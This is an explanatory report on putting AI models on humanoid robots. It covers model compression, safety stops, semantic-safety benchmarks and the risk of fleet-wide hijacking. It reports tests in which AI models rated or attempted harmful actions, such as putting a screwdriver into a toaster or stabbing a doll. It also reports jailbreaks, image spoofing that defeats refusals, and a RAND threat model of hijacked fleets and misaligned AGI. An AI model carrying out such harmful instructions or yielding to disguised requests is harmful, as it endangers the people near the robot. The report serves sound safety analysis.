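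The rounding introduces small errors. According to Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), rounding to 4 bits usually lowers a model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, by one to three points. The best model in the comparison scored 47. Engineers can shrink a model further by rounding some parts more than others. One version of DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese open-weight model with 284 billion parameters, stores most of them in about 2 bits each and the most sensitive ones in 8. It takes up 81 GB and would fit on a T5000. In VLAs, engineers usually leave the part that generates movements at full precision, because rounding errors do the most damage there.

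In distillation, a developer trains a small model to reproduce a larger model's answers, often along with the reasoning that led to them. The evidence on how well this works is mixed. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) found that models made by distillation or by pruning, which removes parts of a trained model, usually had less capability per parameter than the originals.

Distillation worked better in a later example. In Epoch AI's data, a Qwen model with about 32 billion parameters scored 47 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. The Chinese company DeepSeek then distilled its much larger R1 into a Qwen model of the same size, which scored 62 per cent. Training on R1's worked reasoning probably worked better than the methods available to Xiao and colleagues in 2024. Distillation still requires an existing larger model, so it can bring that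 model's capabilities to robots but is unlikely to give them capabilities that larger models lack.

A mixture-of-experts model divides much of its network into blocks called experts. For each token, a small component called a router selects a few experts, and the computer reads only those and the parts that every token uses. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion for each token. This saves time and energy, but all 117 billion still have to be in memory because the router may select different experts for the next token.

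Actual speeds are well below the ceiling. According to Hugging Face, gpt-oss-120b generates 40 to 60 tokens a second on a laptop with a bandwidth of 546 GB a second, for which the formula gives a ceiling of about 214 tokens a second. The T5000 has half that bandwidth, so at the same fraction of its ceiling it would generate 20 to 30 tokens a second. That is fast enough for a robot to plan a household errand but too slow for it to catch a falling glass.

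### How quickly small models improve

Xiao and colleagues proposed a measure of how much capability a model gets from its size, which they call capability density:

*density = parameters a reference model would need for the same score ÷ the model's actual parameters*

A 4-billion-parameter model that scores as well as an 8-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2. The reference models' performance was estimated by training a series of small models, fitting a curve relating size to performance and extending it to larger sizes. Density was then calculated for 29 open-weight models from their scores on five public benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

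The highest density available grew exponentially:

*ln(highest density) = At + B*

Here *t* is time in days, *B* is a constant and *A* is about 0.007, so density doubles every ln 2 ÷ 0.007 = 99 days, or 3.3 months. For example, MiniCPM-1-2.4B matched Mistral 7B four months after Mistral's release with 35 per cent of the parameters.

The team later extended the analysis to 51 models released between February 2023 and April 2025 and found a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. This means that the number of parameters needed for a given score halved every 3.5 months. The researchers call this the densing law, but it is a trend in past data and may not continue.

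Epoch AI measures progress by how long small or open-weight models take to match the best models of any kind. In August 2025 it found that models able to run on a single high-end gaming card matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. For instance, EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion parameters, scored 74 per cent on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, close to the 75 per cent that OpenAI's o1 had scored in December 2024.

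Epoch AI has since published several estimates for open-weight models of any size. The table combines its May 2026 estimate with others listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

| Published | What Epoch AI compared | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Models that fit on one gaming card | 6–12 months |
| October 2025 | Open-weight models, general capability | About 3 months |
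| May 2026 | Open-weight models, general capability | 4 months |
| September 2026 | Open-weight models, reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Open-weight models, cyber capabilities | 6–7 months |

The August 2025 estimate is the most relevant to robots, because the best open-weight models are often far too large for a robot to carry. The largest open-weight model that Li tested in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) had 1.6 trillion parameters, which take up 800 GB at 4 bits each. A gaming card is an imperfect stand-in for a robot's computer, though. The T5000 has more memory than many gaming cards but much less bandwidth, so it can hold a larger model but runs models more slowly. The lag for open-weight models doesn't apply to a company that develops its own leading model, since it could shrink that model for its robots without publishing it.

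Laptops are a closer match on memory. The MacBook Pro's maximum memory was 128 GB throughout the two years to May 2026, the same as the T5000's. Over that period, the score of the best open-weight model the laptop could run rose from 10 to 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, according to Hugging Face. The laptop's memory bandwidth also grew by about half, to 614 GB a second, which makes models run faster but doesn't allow larger ones to fit. A T5000 could hold the same models but would run them at less than half the speed.

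### A trillion parameters on a robot

Suppose a developer releases a trillion-parameter model in December 2026 and the densing law continues to hold. After one halving, a model with 500 billion parameters would match it on benchmarks. After two, 250 billion parameters would be enough, which at 4 bits would take up almost all of the T5000's memory. After three, 125 billion would be enough, taking up about 63 GB and leaving half the memory free. Three halvings take ten and a half months, so the T5000 could hold a model of that capability by about October 2027.

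That fits well with Epoch AI's estimate of a 6 to 12 month lag for gaming cards. The two estimates are not entirely independent, because both rely largely on public benchmarks.

A dense model with 125 billion parameters could generate at most about four tokens a second on the T5000. A mixture-of-experts model of the same total size would be much faster, but it might need more total parameters to reach the same score, which would make the date later.

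The starting size is also uncertain. Developers of the leading closed models generally don't disclose parameter counts. Li estimated them from how many obscure facts each model could recall, and concluded that several may be larger than 1.6 trillion parameters, though any one estimate could be off by a factor of three. Every tenfold increase in the starting size adds 3.3 halvings, or nearly a year. For AGI, the wait for an equivalent model that fits on a robot would begin only once someone had built AGI, and nobody knows how large it would be. If it had 10 trillion parameters, then under the densing law an equivalent model would fit on a T5000 about 22 months later.

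This is a projection of benchmark scores, and there are several reasons to think that a robot's real abilities would lag further behind.

### Do the benchmarks exaggerate?

Developers can tune a model to do well on a well-known test without making it much more useful. Epoch AI cautions that this is more common among small open models, so the real lag may be longer than 6 to 12 months. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public ones but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Epoch AI found longer lags for cyber capabilities and furniture assembly, which also suggests that general scores overstate open models' abilities, although those two skills may just be harder to copy.

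In their best-known result, Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested more than 20 small models on about a million real chat and reasoning queries and found that local models could answer 88.7 per cent. But that figure applies only if a system picks the best local model for each query. Individual models averaged from 49.6 per cent, for one with 4 billion parameters, to 71.4 per cent, for gpt-oss-120b. A robot with room for one model would be closer to these lower figures. Each query also needed only one answer, while a robot has to get many steps right in a row.

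The benchmarks behind the densing law do not test movement, so a model could keep up with the projection in mathematics and coding and still fail to close a ziplock bag. The nearest evidence is Epoch AI's furniture test, in which models reason about photographs of IKEA assembly. The top score rose from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months, so reasoning about physical objects can improve quickly too, but the test does not measure whether a model can physically assemble the furniture.

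### Facts do not shrink as well as reasoning

In the most direct test of the densing law, Li asked models 1,400 factual questions, ranging from well-known facts to the founding years of obscure museums. Li reasoned that a better training method can teach a small model to solve equations, because a few general rules cover many cases. But the model has to store the year a particular museum opened, because no rule gives it. Earlier research estimated that models can store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter.

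If the densing law applied to facts, models of a given size would have gained about 1.3 percentage points a month on Li's questions. Across 100 open-weight models, the gain was about 0.1 points a month, statistically indistinguishable from zero. On GPQA Diamond, which depends more on reasoning, models of a given size gained about two points a month.

Small models are therefore getting better at reasoning but hardly any better at storing facts. By Li's figures, a model with 125 billion parameters would score about 14 points lower on the factual questions than one with a trillion, even if the two were equal at reasoning. A mixture-of-experts design would not avoid this, because the number of facts a model can recall depends more on how many parameters it has in total than on how many it uses for each token.

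This matters less for a robot that can look facts up. A robot that clears tables does not need to know when a museum opened, and it can store manuals and reference works on a solid-state drive, which the T5000 supports. Models often fail to recall rare facts but answer correctly when they can look them up. It is harder when the robot does not realise that it needs to look something up. For example, it might not check whether two cleaning products under the sink give off a poisonous gas if mixed. That fact is common enough for a small model to have stored, but less familiar hazards may not be.

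### Thinking takes time

Many of the recent gains in small models come from training them to reason at length before they answer. Qwen3.6 27B, a dense model released in April 2026, scores 46 on the Artificial Analysis index, one point below the much larger DeepSeek V4 Flash. It takes up 15 GB at 4 bits per weight, so it would fit easily in a T5000's memory.

However, it can generate at most about 18 tokens a second there. If it generated 2,000 tokens of reasoning before answering, the robot would wait almost two minutes. A data centre can do the same reasoning much faster because its memory has many times the bandwidth. Long inputs slow the model further. Hugging Face reports that on recent laptops, speed falls by 30 to 50 per cent once the text and images in use exceed about 10,000 tokens.

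*Characterizing VLA Models* measured a VLA that reasoned in words before each movement. It took 200 to 300 times too long for a robot that needs ten updates a second, which works out at 20 to 30 seconds a step. Generating tokens took up about three-quarters of that time. Simulations of models with up to 100 billion parameters on future robot computers with faster memory showed large improvements, but the models still fell short of ten updates a second.

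A robot does not have to reason before every movement. It can spend 20 seconds deciding how to clear a table and leave the movements to a small VLA such as Google's On-Device 2. The delay is more serious when the situation changes, for example if a child runs into the kitchen while the robot is carrying a hot pan. The robot would then have to react with its smaller, faster models, which are least able to work out what the situation means.

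### Will robots get more memory?

The projection assumes that robots will carry 128 GB of memory, but part of the market is moving toward less. In July 2026 Nvidia announced two computers due in early 2027, the T3000 with 32 GB and the T2000 with 16 GB. The company presented the T3000 as a way to cut costs while memory prices are high. The humanoid makers UBTech and Agile Robots have reduced their software's memory use by up to 15 GB, which let them switch from a 64 GB version of the older Orin computer to a 32 GB one.

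The T3000 is about half the size of the T5000 and draws about half the power, but it has the same bandwidth. Its advertised arithmetic performance is less than half the T5000's, yet Nvidia says it runs language models and VLAs at similar speeds, as the bandwidth formula would predict for models small enough to fit in its memory.

A model as capable as the trillion-parameter one would take longer to fit on the cheaper computer. After four halvings, the equivalent model would need about 31 GB, leaving almost no memory for the rest of the robot's software. After five, it would need about 16 GB. If the densing law held, the fifth halving would come in about May 2028, seven months after an equivalent model could fit on the T5000.

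## How could one of these robots hurt someone by accident?

A robot can injure someone through a physical failure, such as falling on them or not stopping in time. It can also do so when its AI misjudges a situation and does something dangerous, even though every part of the machine works as designed. Engineers have long experience of preventing physical failures, but many of their methods depend on cutting the power, which makes a two-legged robot fall over. Misjudgment hardly arises with a factory arm that repeats one programmed movement, but it is a much greater risk with a robot that will try whatever people ask of it.

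### Why a humanoid can't simply switch off

When a person comes too close to a factory machine, a sensor usually triggers an automatic halt called a protective stop. The simplest kind cuts power to the motors. The machine then brakes or coasts to a standstill and stays there without electricity or software. This also works for a four-wheeled robot, which rolls to a halt and remains upright.

A humanoid stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance. Without power it topples, and the fall releases roughly this much energy:

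*energy in joules = mass in kilograms × 9.8 × height of the centre of mass in metres*

A 70-kilogram robot with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor would release about 600 joules if it fell over, about as much as a 10-kilogram weight falling six metres. If the robot toppled like a rigid pole 1.8 metres tall, its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres a second. The floor would absorb much of the energy, but the fall could still badly injure a child standing beside the robot.

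Standards for machine safety generally assume that a machine is safe once its power is off, but a humanoid robot can fall over when it loses power. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) at the engineering company Siemens call this mismatch the fail-passive gap in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*. They built a test cell to find out where the established safety methods stop working. In it, a Unitree G1 humanoid carried small cubes between two stations in a space of 3 by 1.5 metres. A light curtain, which detects anyone who breaks its beams, guarded the open side. When someone broke a beam, a certified controller sent the robot a wireless command to stop and remain standing.

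Established methods can assess every part of this system up to the point where the command leaves the controller. For a comparable Siemens emergency stop that cuts the power, the estimated probability of a dangerous failure anywhere in the chain is about 7 in a billion per hour. Ding and colleagues could not estimate this for the humanoid, because its stop depends on Unitree's own balancing software, whose failure rate nobody has established, and on an onboard computer that is not safety-rated.

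Stopping too abruptly can also make the robot fall. It can slow down quickly with both feet on the ground, but if one foot is in the air, it has to finish the step first. The G1 took between 0.3 and 1.0 seconds to stop after receiving the command. From the broken beam to the standstill, it took about 1.1 seconds at worst.

Ding and colleagues also tested what happened when the robot lost its connection to the controller, interrupting it three times in each of four ways, such as switching off the wireless access point. The robot came to a balanced standstill within 1.3 seconds in all 12 trials. That is encouraging, but a robot that fell in one stop out of twenty would still be more likely than not to get through 12 trials without falling.

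Even after a successful stop, the robot needs power and working software for as long as it stands there. An alternative is to kneel. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* that Agility Robotics' latest humanoid drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. If kneeling halved the height of the centre of mass, a fall would release half the energy. This only reduces the problem, because the robot still has to get down without toppling.

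A robot can also hurt someone after it falls. Futurism's *Video Shows Man Bleeding After Flailing Robot Kicks Him in Nose* describes a Unitree G1 that lost its balance while performing for a crowd in China. A man who appeared to be its operator tried to catch it, and its thrashing limbs hit him in the face. Eren Chen, who says he works for another robotics firm, blamed Unitree's training, which he said teaches its robots to get up by any means after a fall. This explanation is plausible, because training that rewards only standing up would not discourage a robot from kicking people nearby.

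### How far away a robot has to stay

Engineers calculate a protective separation distance for robots that work near people. It is the shortest distance allowed between a person and any hazardous moving part. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) sets out the formula from an international technical specification for collaborative robots. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the 2025 revision of the main industrial robot standard moved the formula into a binding annex. If the robot brakes evenly, the formula becomes:

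*distance = p × (r + b) + v × r + v × b ÷ 2 + margins*

Here *p* is the person's speed towards the robot, *v* is the robot's speed towards the person, *r* is the robot's reaction time and *b* is its braking time. The margins allow for errors in locating the person and the robot, and for how far a hand can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it.

The standard value for a person's walking speed is 1.6 metres a second. The table applies the formula, without the margins, to a robot that moves at 1 metre a second and takes half a second to brake.

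| Part of the distance | Reaction time 0.1 s | Reaction time 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks | 0.96 m | 1.60 m |
| Robot moves before it brakes | 0.10 m | 0.50 m |
| Robot moves while it brakes | 0.25 m | 0.25 m |
| Total | 1.31 m | 2.35 m |

Each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 26 centimetres to the total. The person's walking makes up most of that total in both cases, so slowing the robot helps less than one might expect.

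A fixed arm with a fast controller needs far less room. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives an example of an arm that reacts in 4 milliseconds, brakes in a tenth of a second and needs about 24 centimetres, before most of the margins are added. That figure assumes that the arm stops within 5 centimetres. But an arm braking evenly from the example's top speed of 5 metres a second would travel 25 centimetres, which would raise the total to about 44 centimetres.

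A humanoid is harder to stop quickly because it has legs. In the Siemens cell, the sensors, controller, wireless link and receiver together took about 0.12 seconds in bad but normal conditions, and the G1 then took up to a second to stop. With those times, a robot walking at 1 metre a second would need about 2.4 metres of clearance. Faster computing could hardly shorten that distance, because most of the delay comes after the robot starts to stop.

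Engineers can also use the formula to find how fast a robot may move at a given distance from a person, as *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) does. Suppose the robot in the table is 1 metre from someone and can brake as hard as before. It could approach at up to 0.77 metres a second if its reaction time were 0.1 seconds, but only 0.15 metres a second if it were 0.5 seconds. With the slower reaction time, it couldn't approach at all if the person were closer than 80 centimetres, because they could cover that distance before it reacted.

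These distances are practical in a warehouse aisle but not in a kitchen, where a robot that hands someone a cup has to come within arm's reach. The usual alternative for collaborative robots is to allow contact but limit its force by keeping the arm slow and its motors weak. That can make a bump from a moving hand tolerable, but it doesn't make it safe for a 70-kilogram robot to fall on someone.

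### What this means for a slow or remote model

The reaction time in the formula runs from the moment a person comes into view to the moment the robot begins to brake. With a planner like Figure's, waiting for the next update can take a tenth of a second. The VLA that reasoned in words before each movement took 20 to 30 seconds per step, long enough for a person to walk more than 30 metres.

A remote model adds network delay. The robot needs enough room for the longest delay its designers allow, not just the average delay. The Siemens team's wireless link normally took 30 to 39 milliseconds, but the system waited up to 192 milliseconds before it treated the connection as lost. At the speeds in the table, the robot would travel about 40 centimetres further in that extra time. The link ran within a single small cell, and a connection to a distant data centre has many more places where a message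 can be delayed.

The stop should therefore come from a small, fast program on the robot with direct access to the sensors. A reasoning model can trigger additional stops, but the robot should not depend on the model to stop, and the model should not be able to cancel a stop triggered by the fast program. The robot also needs a timer, like the G1's, that halts it when messages from a remote system stop arriving.

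According to Hansen and Xu, Google's planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, can halt a humanoid when a person is nearby and let it resume once the area is clear. This could catch hazards that a simpler sensor would miss, but Google offers ER 2 as an online service, so the halt may depend on a connection. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes a similar feature in the earlier 1.5 models as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

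The automatic restart is another weakness. In the Siemens cell, the robot stayed still until a person had cleared the area and confirmed this on a control panel. A robot that restarts when its camera no longer detects anyone may start moving while a person is crouched behind a table.

### Dangers that depend on meaning

A robot can keep its distance from people and stay balanced, but still start a fire by putting a tea towel on a hot stove. To avoid this, it needs semantic safety, the ability to understand a situation well enough to tell that an action would be dangerous. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), Google DeepMind's technical report on an earlier generation of its robot models, describes semantic safety in terms of countless commonsense constraints, many of which rarely come up. Engineers can't write a rule for each one, so they rely on the model's general knowledge.

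Google DeepMind has published a series of tests of this ability, named after Isaac Asimov, the science-fiction writer who devised the Three Laws of Robotics.

| Test | Released | What the AI model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| ASIMOV | March 2025 | Judge the safety of situations and actions |
| ASIMOV-2.0 | 2025 | Judge how serious an injury risk is, recognise danger in videos, and respect physical limits |
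| ASIMOV-Agentic | July 2026 | Refuse unsafe commands, judge whether a task is possible, and ask a person when unsure |
| ASIMOV-Jailbreak | November 2026 | Refuse unsafe requests that someone has disguised |

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), which introduced the first test, also proposed a remedy. It gave models a constitution, a set of written rules for the robot's behaviour, and amended the rules automatically. The amendments could bring the models' answers closer to the desired ones, whether people or a model had written the original rules. The method still depends on the model recognising that a rule applies to what the camera shows.

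ASIMOV-2.0 added video. In one example from Google DeepMind, a model is given footage of a child near an electrical outlet, identifies the risk of electric shock and puts the last moment to intervene at 3.5 seconds. A robot could use that warning only if the model produced it quickly enough. An answer that took ten seconds would still be marked correct on a written test, but it would come too late to protect the child.

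ASIMOV-Agentic is closer to what a robot does during a task. According to Parada, it tests whether the reasoning model, which directs a VLA and other tools, refuses to use them unsafely and asks for help when uncertain. Parada gives no scores for this test but reports that ER 2 is Google's safest robotics model to date on two others, which cover following safety constraints and detecting people nearby.

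Two press accounts give different figures for Google's results on ASIMOV-Jailbreak. Infobae reports that Gemini 4 Argon, the large language model that oversees the robot's decisions, resisted 99.5 per cent of the disguised requests, compared with 82 per cent for ER 2. UA.News, citing Ars Technica, gives 98.8 and 73.5 per cent. The two outlets may be citing different parts of the test or different scoring methods. In both accounts, the failure rate falls sharply, from roughly one in four or five to about one in a hundred or less.

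That improvement came from a leading language model too large to run on a robot. It is therefore weak evidence about the judgment of a robot working without a connection, because the smaller model on board may lack information about obscure hazards.

Gemini Robotics 2.5 also includes a method that reviews the robot's reasoning while it acts. Infobae reports that in Google DeepMind's tests, safe completion of tasks rose by 33 per cent when obstacles were close and by 43 per cent when people were close. These gains are hard to interpret without the starting rates. If the 43 per cent is a relative increase, it could mean a rise from 30 to 43 per cent of tasks or from 60 to 86 per cent.

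### From written answers to real robot arms

In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024), Hundt and other outside researchers found serious lapses in language models tested in robot roles such as home assistance and rescue. They tested whether a robot's behaviour, including how close it came to people and what expression it showed, would depend on who the person was, and whether the models would approve of harmful tasks.

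In a summary for Carnegie Mellon University, Lindahl (2025) reports that several models rated it "acceptable" or "feasible" for a robot to intimidate office workers with a kitchen knife or to photograph someone in a shower without consent. One model proposed that a robot should show disgust towards people identified as Christian, Muslim or Jewish. The researchers warned against putting a language model in sole control of a physical robot.

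Some of those ratings are less alarming than others, because a task can be rated feasible without being recommended. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But the study drew attention to a risk that a test of obvious hazards would miss. A robot could cause harm just by being slower to help some people than others.

A robot can recognise a danger and still act unsafely. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes a test called AgentSafe in which many AI agents noticed a hazard but still produced an unsafe plan. In SafeAgentBench, an earlier test, even the most cautious of eight systems rejected only 10 per cent of explicitly hazardous tasks.

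Robocurve has since run safety trials with physical arms. In its RoboHarm test of September 2026, three models controlled a pair of arms and received five instructions that a safe robot should refuse, such as putting a screwdriver into a toaster or stabbing a baby doll. Each model had 100 trials. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* reports how often each model attempted the task and how often it succeeded.

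| Model | Attempts in 100 trials | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 80 | 34 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 97 | 60 |
| MolmoAct2 (Ai2) | 71 | 6 |

Fable refused to stab the doll in all 20 trials but attempted all of the other 80 tasks. It may have refused because the instruction named a violent act or because the target looked human, and the test can't show which. It did not refuse instructions that were dangerous because of how ordinary objects would interact. This kind of mistake could cause an accident at home, where someone might not realise that an instruction is dangerous.

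MolmoAct2, a specialised robot model, did less damage because it completed few of the tasks, which Robocurve attributes to limited capability rather than caution. As such models become more dexterous, they will do more damage unless developers also improve the models' judgment.

In November, Robocurve's RoboSpoof test examined how much the models' refusals depended on a clear view. Five models controlled two robot arms on five hazardous tasks, with 300 trials for each version of the camera image. The models attempted the dangerous action in 27 per cent of trials with the normal image and 88 per cent with a blurred one, according to ASCII.jp's *人形をリンゴに見せると、AIロボットは刃物で刺そうとする？* (2026). When the researchers altered the image to make the scene look harmless, the models attempted it in 97 per cent.

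These figures are not accident rates, because the researchers gave the harmful instructions and blurred the images on purpose, and no model started a dangerous task on its own. The 27 per cent is also far below the rates in RoboHarm, perhaps because the models and task details differed, so neither test gives a reliable figure for robots in general.

The threefold increase within RoboSpoof is more informative, because the models and tasks stayed the same. Steam, a greasy lens or poor light can also blur a robot's view, though perhaps less severely. A person who couldn't see what was on the table would usually look again before using a knife. A robot could similarly treat a bad image as a reason to stop and ask, which is close to what ASIMOV-Agentic tests.

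### What layers of protection leave uncovered

Robot developers generally use several layers of protection against both kinds of accident. Google DeepMind compares its layers to slices of Swiss cheese, because each has holes but a hazard causes an accident only if it gets through all of them.

The reasoning model, at the top, can refuse a request, choose a safer plan or ask a person. The motion controller below it avoids collisions, keeps the robot balanced and carries out protective stops. If both fail, the hardware limits the harm, for example through weaker motors, padding or joints that give way on contact. The robot's users can add further protection, such as the barriers that BMW put up around Figure's robot.

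The benefit depends on the layers failing for different reasons. If three layers each miss one hazard in ten independently, only one in a thousand gets past all three. If the same smeared camera lens can blind all three at once, as many as one in ten could get through. A separate distance sensor for the protective stop would therefore improve safety more than a second AI model that uses the same video.

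Separate sensors do not help when recognizing the danger requires understanding the action. An arm that lowers a screwdriver into a toaster moves slowly, touches nobody and uses very little force, so neither the motion controller nor the hardware limits would stop it. Only the reasoning model can prevent the accident. In RoboHarm, the two language models refused in only 2 of the 160 trials that did not involve the doll.

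The same problem arises when a robot loses its connection to a remote reasoning model, because the onboard controller can't detect whether the task has become dangerous. Stopping is often the right response, but not if the robot is holding a hot pan or blocking a fire exit. The developer has to decide in advance which tasks the robot may finish by itself and how it should abandon the others.

Falls are a weakness in the lower layers. The balancing software is meant to carry out the protective stop, so if it fails, the robot starts to fall and loses its means of stopping safely at the same time. Padding and lighter construction can reduce the injury. Keeping people out of the area where the robot could fall is more dependable, but it rules out much of the work that companies are designing home robots to do.

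It is also not always clear who has tested the complete machine. Google DeepMind tells prospective users that it has not tested its models on every make of robot and that they are responsible for using the models safely. A model that passed its tests on one robot may be used to control another with different strength, reach or braking.

### Injuries so far

Futurism reports single incidents of injuries and near misses. Besides the man with the bleeding nose, a G1 imitating a man's martial-arts moves kicked him in the groin. A whistleblower at Figure alleged that one of its robots malfunctioned, narrowly missed an employee and punched a refrigerator hard enough to gash its steel door. The whistleblower also warned that the company's robots were strong enough to crush a skull.

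In all three cases, the failure appears to have been in the robot's movement or in keeping people at a distance. The evidence of misjudgment comes from tests, perhaps because few humanoids have yet taken open-ended requests from the public. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies published between 2021 and 2025 and found that most of them also concerned physical safety, with less attention to software security, standards and social effects.

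Much better data exist on ordinary accidents. The injury scenarios in ASIMOV-2.0 draw on NEISS, a US system that collects emergency department records of product-related injuries. Developers can use such records to help teach a model which situations hurt people, but they can't use them to estimate how often humanoids injure people.

To estimate how often humanoids injure people, researchers would need to know how many hours the robots spend near people as well as how many injuries occur. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that serious injuries occur less than once in a million hours would require about three million hours without one. A fleet of 1,000 robots working eight hours a day would take about a year to do that. Any major change to their software would make the earlier hours weaker evidence of safety.

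## Could many robots be turned to harm at once?

No publicly known attacker has hijacked a fleet of general-purpose robots and used it against people, but parts of that scenario have already happened. An engineer accidentally gained access to thousands of strangers' robot vacuums, and more than a thousand driverless taxis stalled in one city on the same day. An attack by thousands of humanoids would also require capable robots in the right places and something to direct them.

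### RAND's argument

Vermeer and colleagues at RAND argue that an attacker could take control of many robots at once. Attackers can hack a robot's computer like any other, and many robots run the same software, so one weakness could give an attacker control of all of them. The harm they could then do depends on the robot, since a hacked vacuum cleaner can do little, but a humanoid with good hands could do much of what a person can. If the robot's own computer can also run an AGI, the attacker can give the AGI a goal and leave it to work out how to achieve it.

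Robots with all these features would be "one software update or hack away" from serving an adversary, and they would already be inside homes or factories when the attack began. Vermeer and colleagues compare them to an insider threat, the security term for someone who does damage from a trusted position inside an organisation.

The possible harm ranges from frightening one person to war, depending on who controls the robots.

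| Who controls the robots | Least severe harm | Most severe harm |
|---|---|---|
| One person | Stalking or extortion | A mass-casualty event |
| An organised group | Threats against a rival group | Several mass-casualty events |
| A hostile state | Threats against leaders and their families | General warfare |

Their most detailed example is a hypothetical attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, in which robots, driverless vehicles and drones carry explosives to fuel tanks while other vehicles keep the emergency services away. About a million people live or work in the area, and the attack would disrupt a third of the country's container-shipping capacity.

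In the worst cases, the attacker could be a state or a misaligned AGI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. The paper does not cover combat robots that a country builds for its own forces.

A manufacturer could turn many of its robots to harm at once through the updates it already controls, without hacking them. This is one reason Vermeer and colleagues worry about American dependence on Chinese suppliers, which now ship nearly all the world's humanoid robots. Perlo and colleagues have a related concern about the owners of large robot fleets, and mention a coup as an extreme possibility.

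### What security researchers have found

There is good evidence that one weakness can expose many robots. In early 2026 the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his new DJI robot vacuum with a game controller. He discovered that DJI's servers gave him an owner's access to nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, according to Fortune (2026). He could have watched their live cameras, switched on their microphones and drawn floor plans of strangers' homes. He reported the flaw instead, and DJI fixed it, according to the OECD's *Security Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach* (2026).

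In September 2025, two security researchers disclosed a flaw that gave an attacker complete control of several Unitree models, including two humanoids and two robot dogs. A compromised robot could also take over others nearby without human involvement. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) called this the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid, as far as the magazine knew.

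In August 2026, another researcher published a second flaw of this kind in Unitree's G1 humanoid, but tested it on only two robots in one room. Unitree has since released an update that reportedly blocks the flaw, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026).

The vacuum flaw had a much longer reach than the humanoid ones because it went through the company's servers, which every connected machine contacts, wherever it is. An attack that passes between neighbouring robots keeps growing only if each compromised robot meets, on average, more than one other vulnerable robot. That could happen in a warehouse full of humanoids but is unlikely in a town with only three.

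Such flaws are common, and manufacturers are slow to fix them. A group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON launched a public database of them in December 2026. Only about half of its 255 robot-specific records had a confirmed fix, compared with 90 per cent of its records for AI software. The group judged from its own analysis, not from actual attacks, that 81 of the robot flaws could seriously affect physical safety.

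According to *SoK*, a review of humanoid security (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025), humanoids are vulnerable to attack partly because they run on ordinary networked software, such as the Linux operating system, and receive updates over the air. They therefore have the weaknesses of office computers as well as those of machines, and an attack on one component can spread to the rest of the robot. The review lists 39 known attacks and 35 defences.

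None of this shows what thousands of hijacked humanoids could do. A later review of robots that run large AI models, *SoK* (2026), found comparatively little evidence about the security of the wider systems that robots depend on. (Security researchers often use the title "SoK", short for "systematisation of knowledge", for reviews of this kind.)

### Do fleets share models and updates?

Robots from one manufacturer usually run the same software. Figure's original Helix used one set of weights for all its behaviours, according to The Robot Report. Figure says that updates give its working robots new abilities every week, according to Sacra's *Figure's Robot-as-a-Service Strategy*. In January 2026, 1X (2026) announced an update meant to let its NEO humanoid attempt tasks with objects and in places it had never encountered. An update can therefore change what a robot can do after someone has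 bought it.

Robots from different manufacturers have less in common. Agibot, LG Electronics, Neura Robotics and several others are adopting Nvidia's GR00T models, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia and robotics leaders take physical AI to the real world*. Nvidia also names ten humanoid makers, including Figure, 1X and Boston Dynamics, that build with its simulation tools and related models. But a manufacturer that uses GR00T typically trains its own copy further and sends it to its robots through its own servers, so an attacker who broke into one company's update system would not automatically reach another's robots.

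Robots that share a model can still share its weaknesses. Perlo and colleagues describe research in which people got commercial robots to ignore their safety rules by disguising harmful requests, a technique known as jailbreaking. A disguised request that works on one robot may work on any other with the same model, even one from a different manufacturer, but the attacker would need a way to deliver the request to each robot.

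Nvidia would be a more worrying point of entry. If someone tampered with one of its base models before release, several manufacturers might pass the fault on without noticing. Their own testing and further training might remove it, but only if they knew what to look for.

Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, expects shared models to let new abilities spread quickly between uses and types of robot. He adds that most such systems are still in research, pilots or early commercial use, and that safety certification, installation and maintenance slow their deployment. The shared fleet that RAND describes is therefore only partly in place.

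### When a whole fleet fails

Driverless taxis that share software can fail together even without an attack. On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco, and more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. One stalled car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority.

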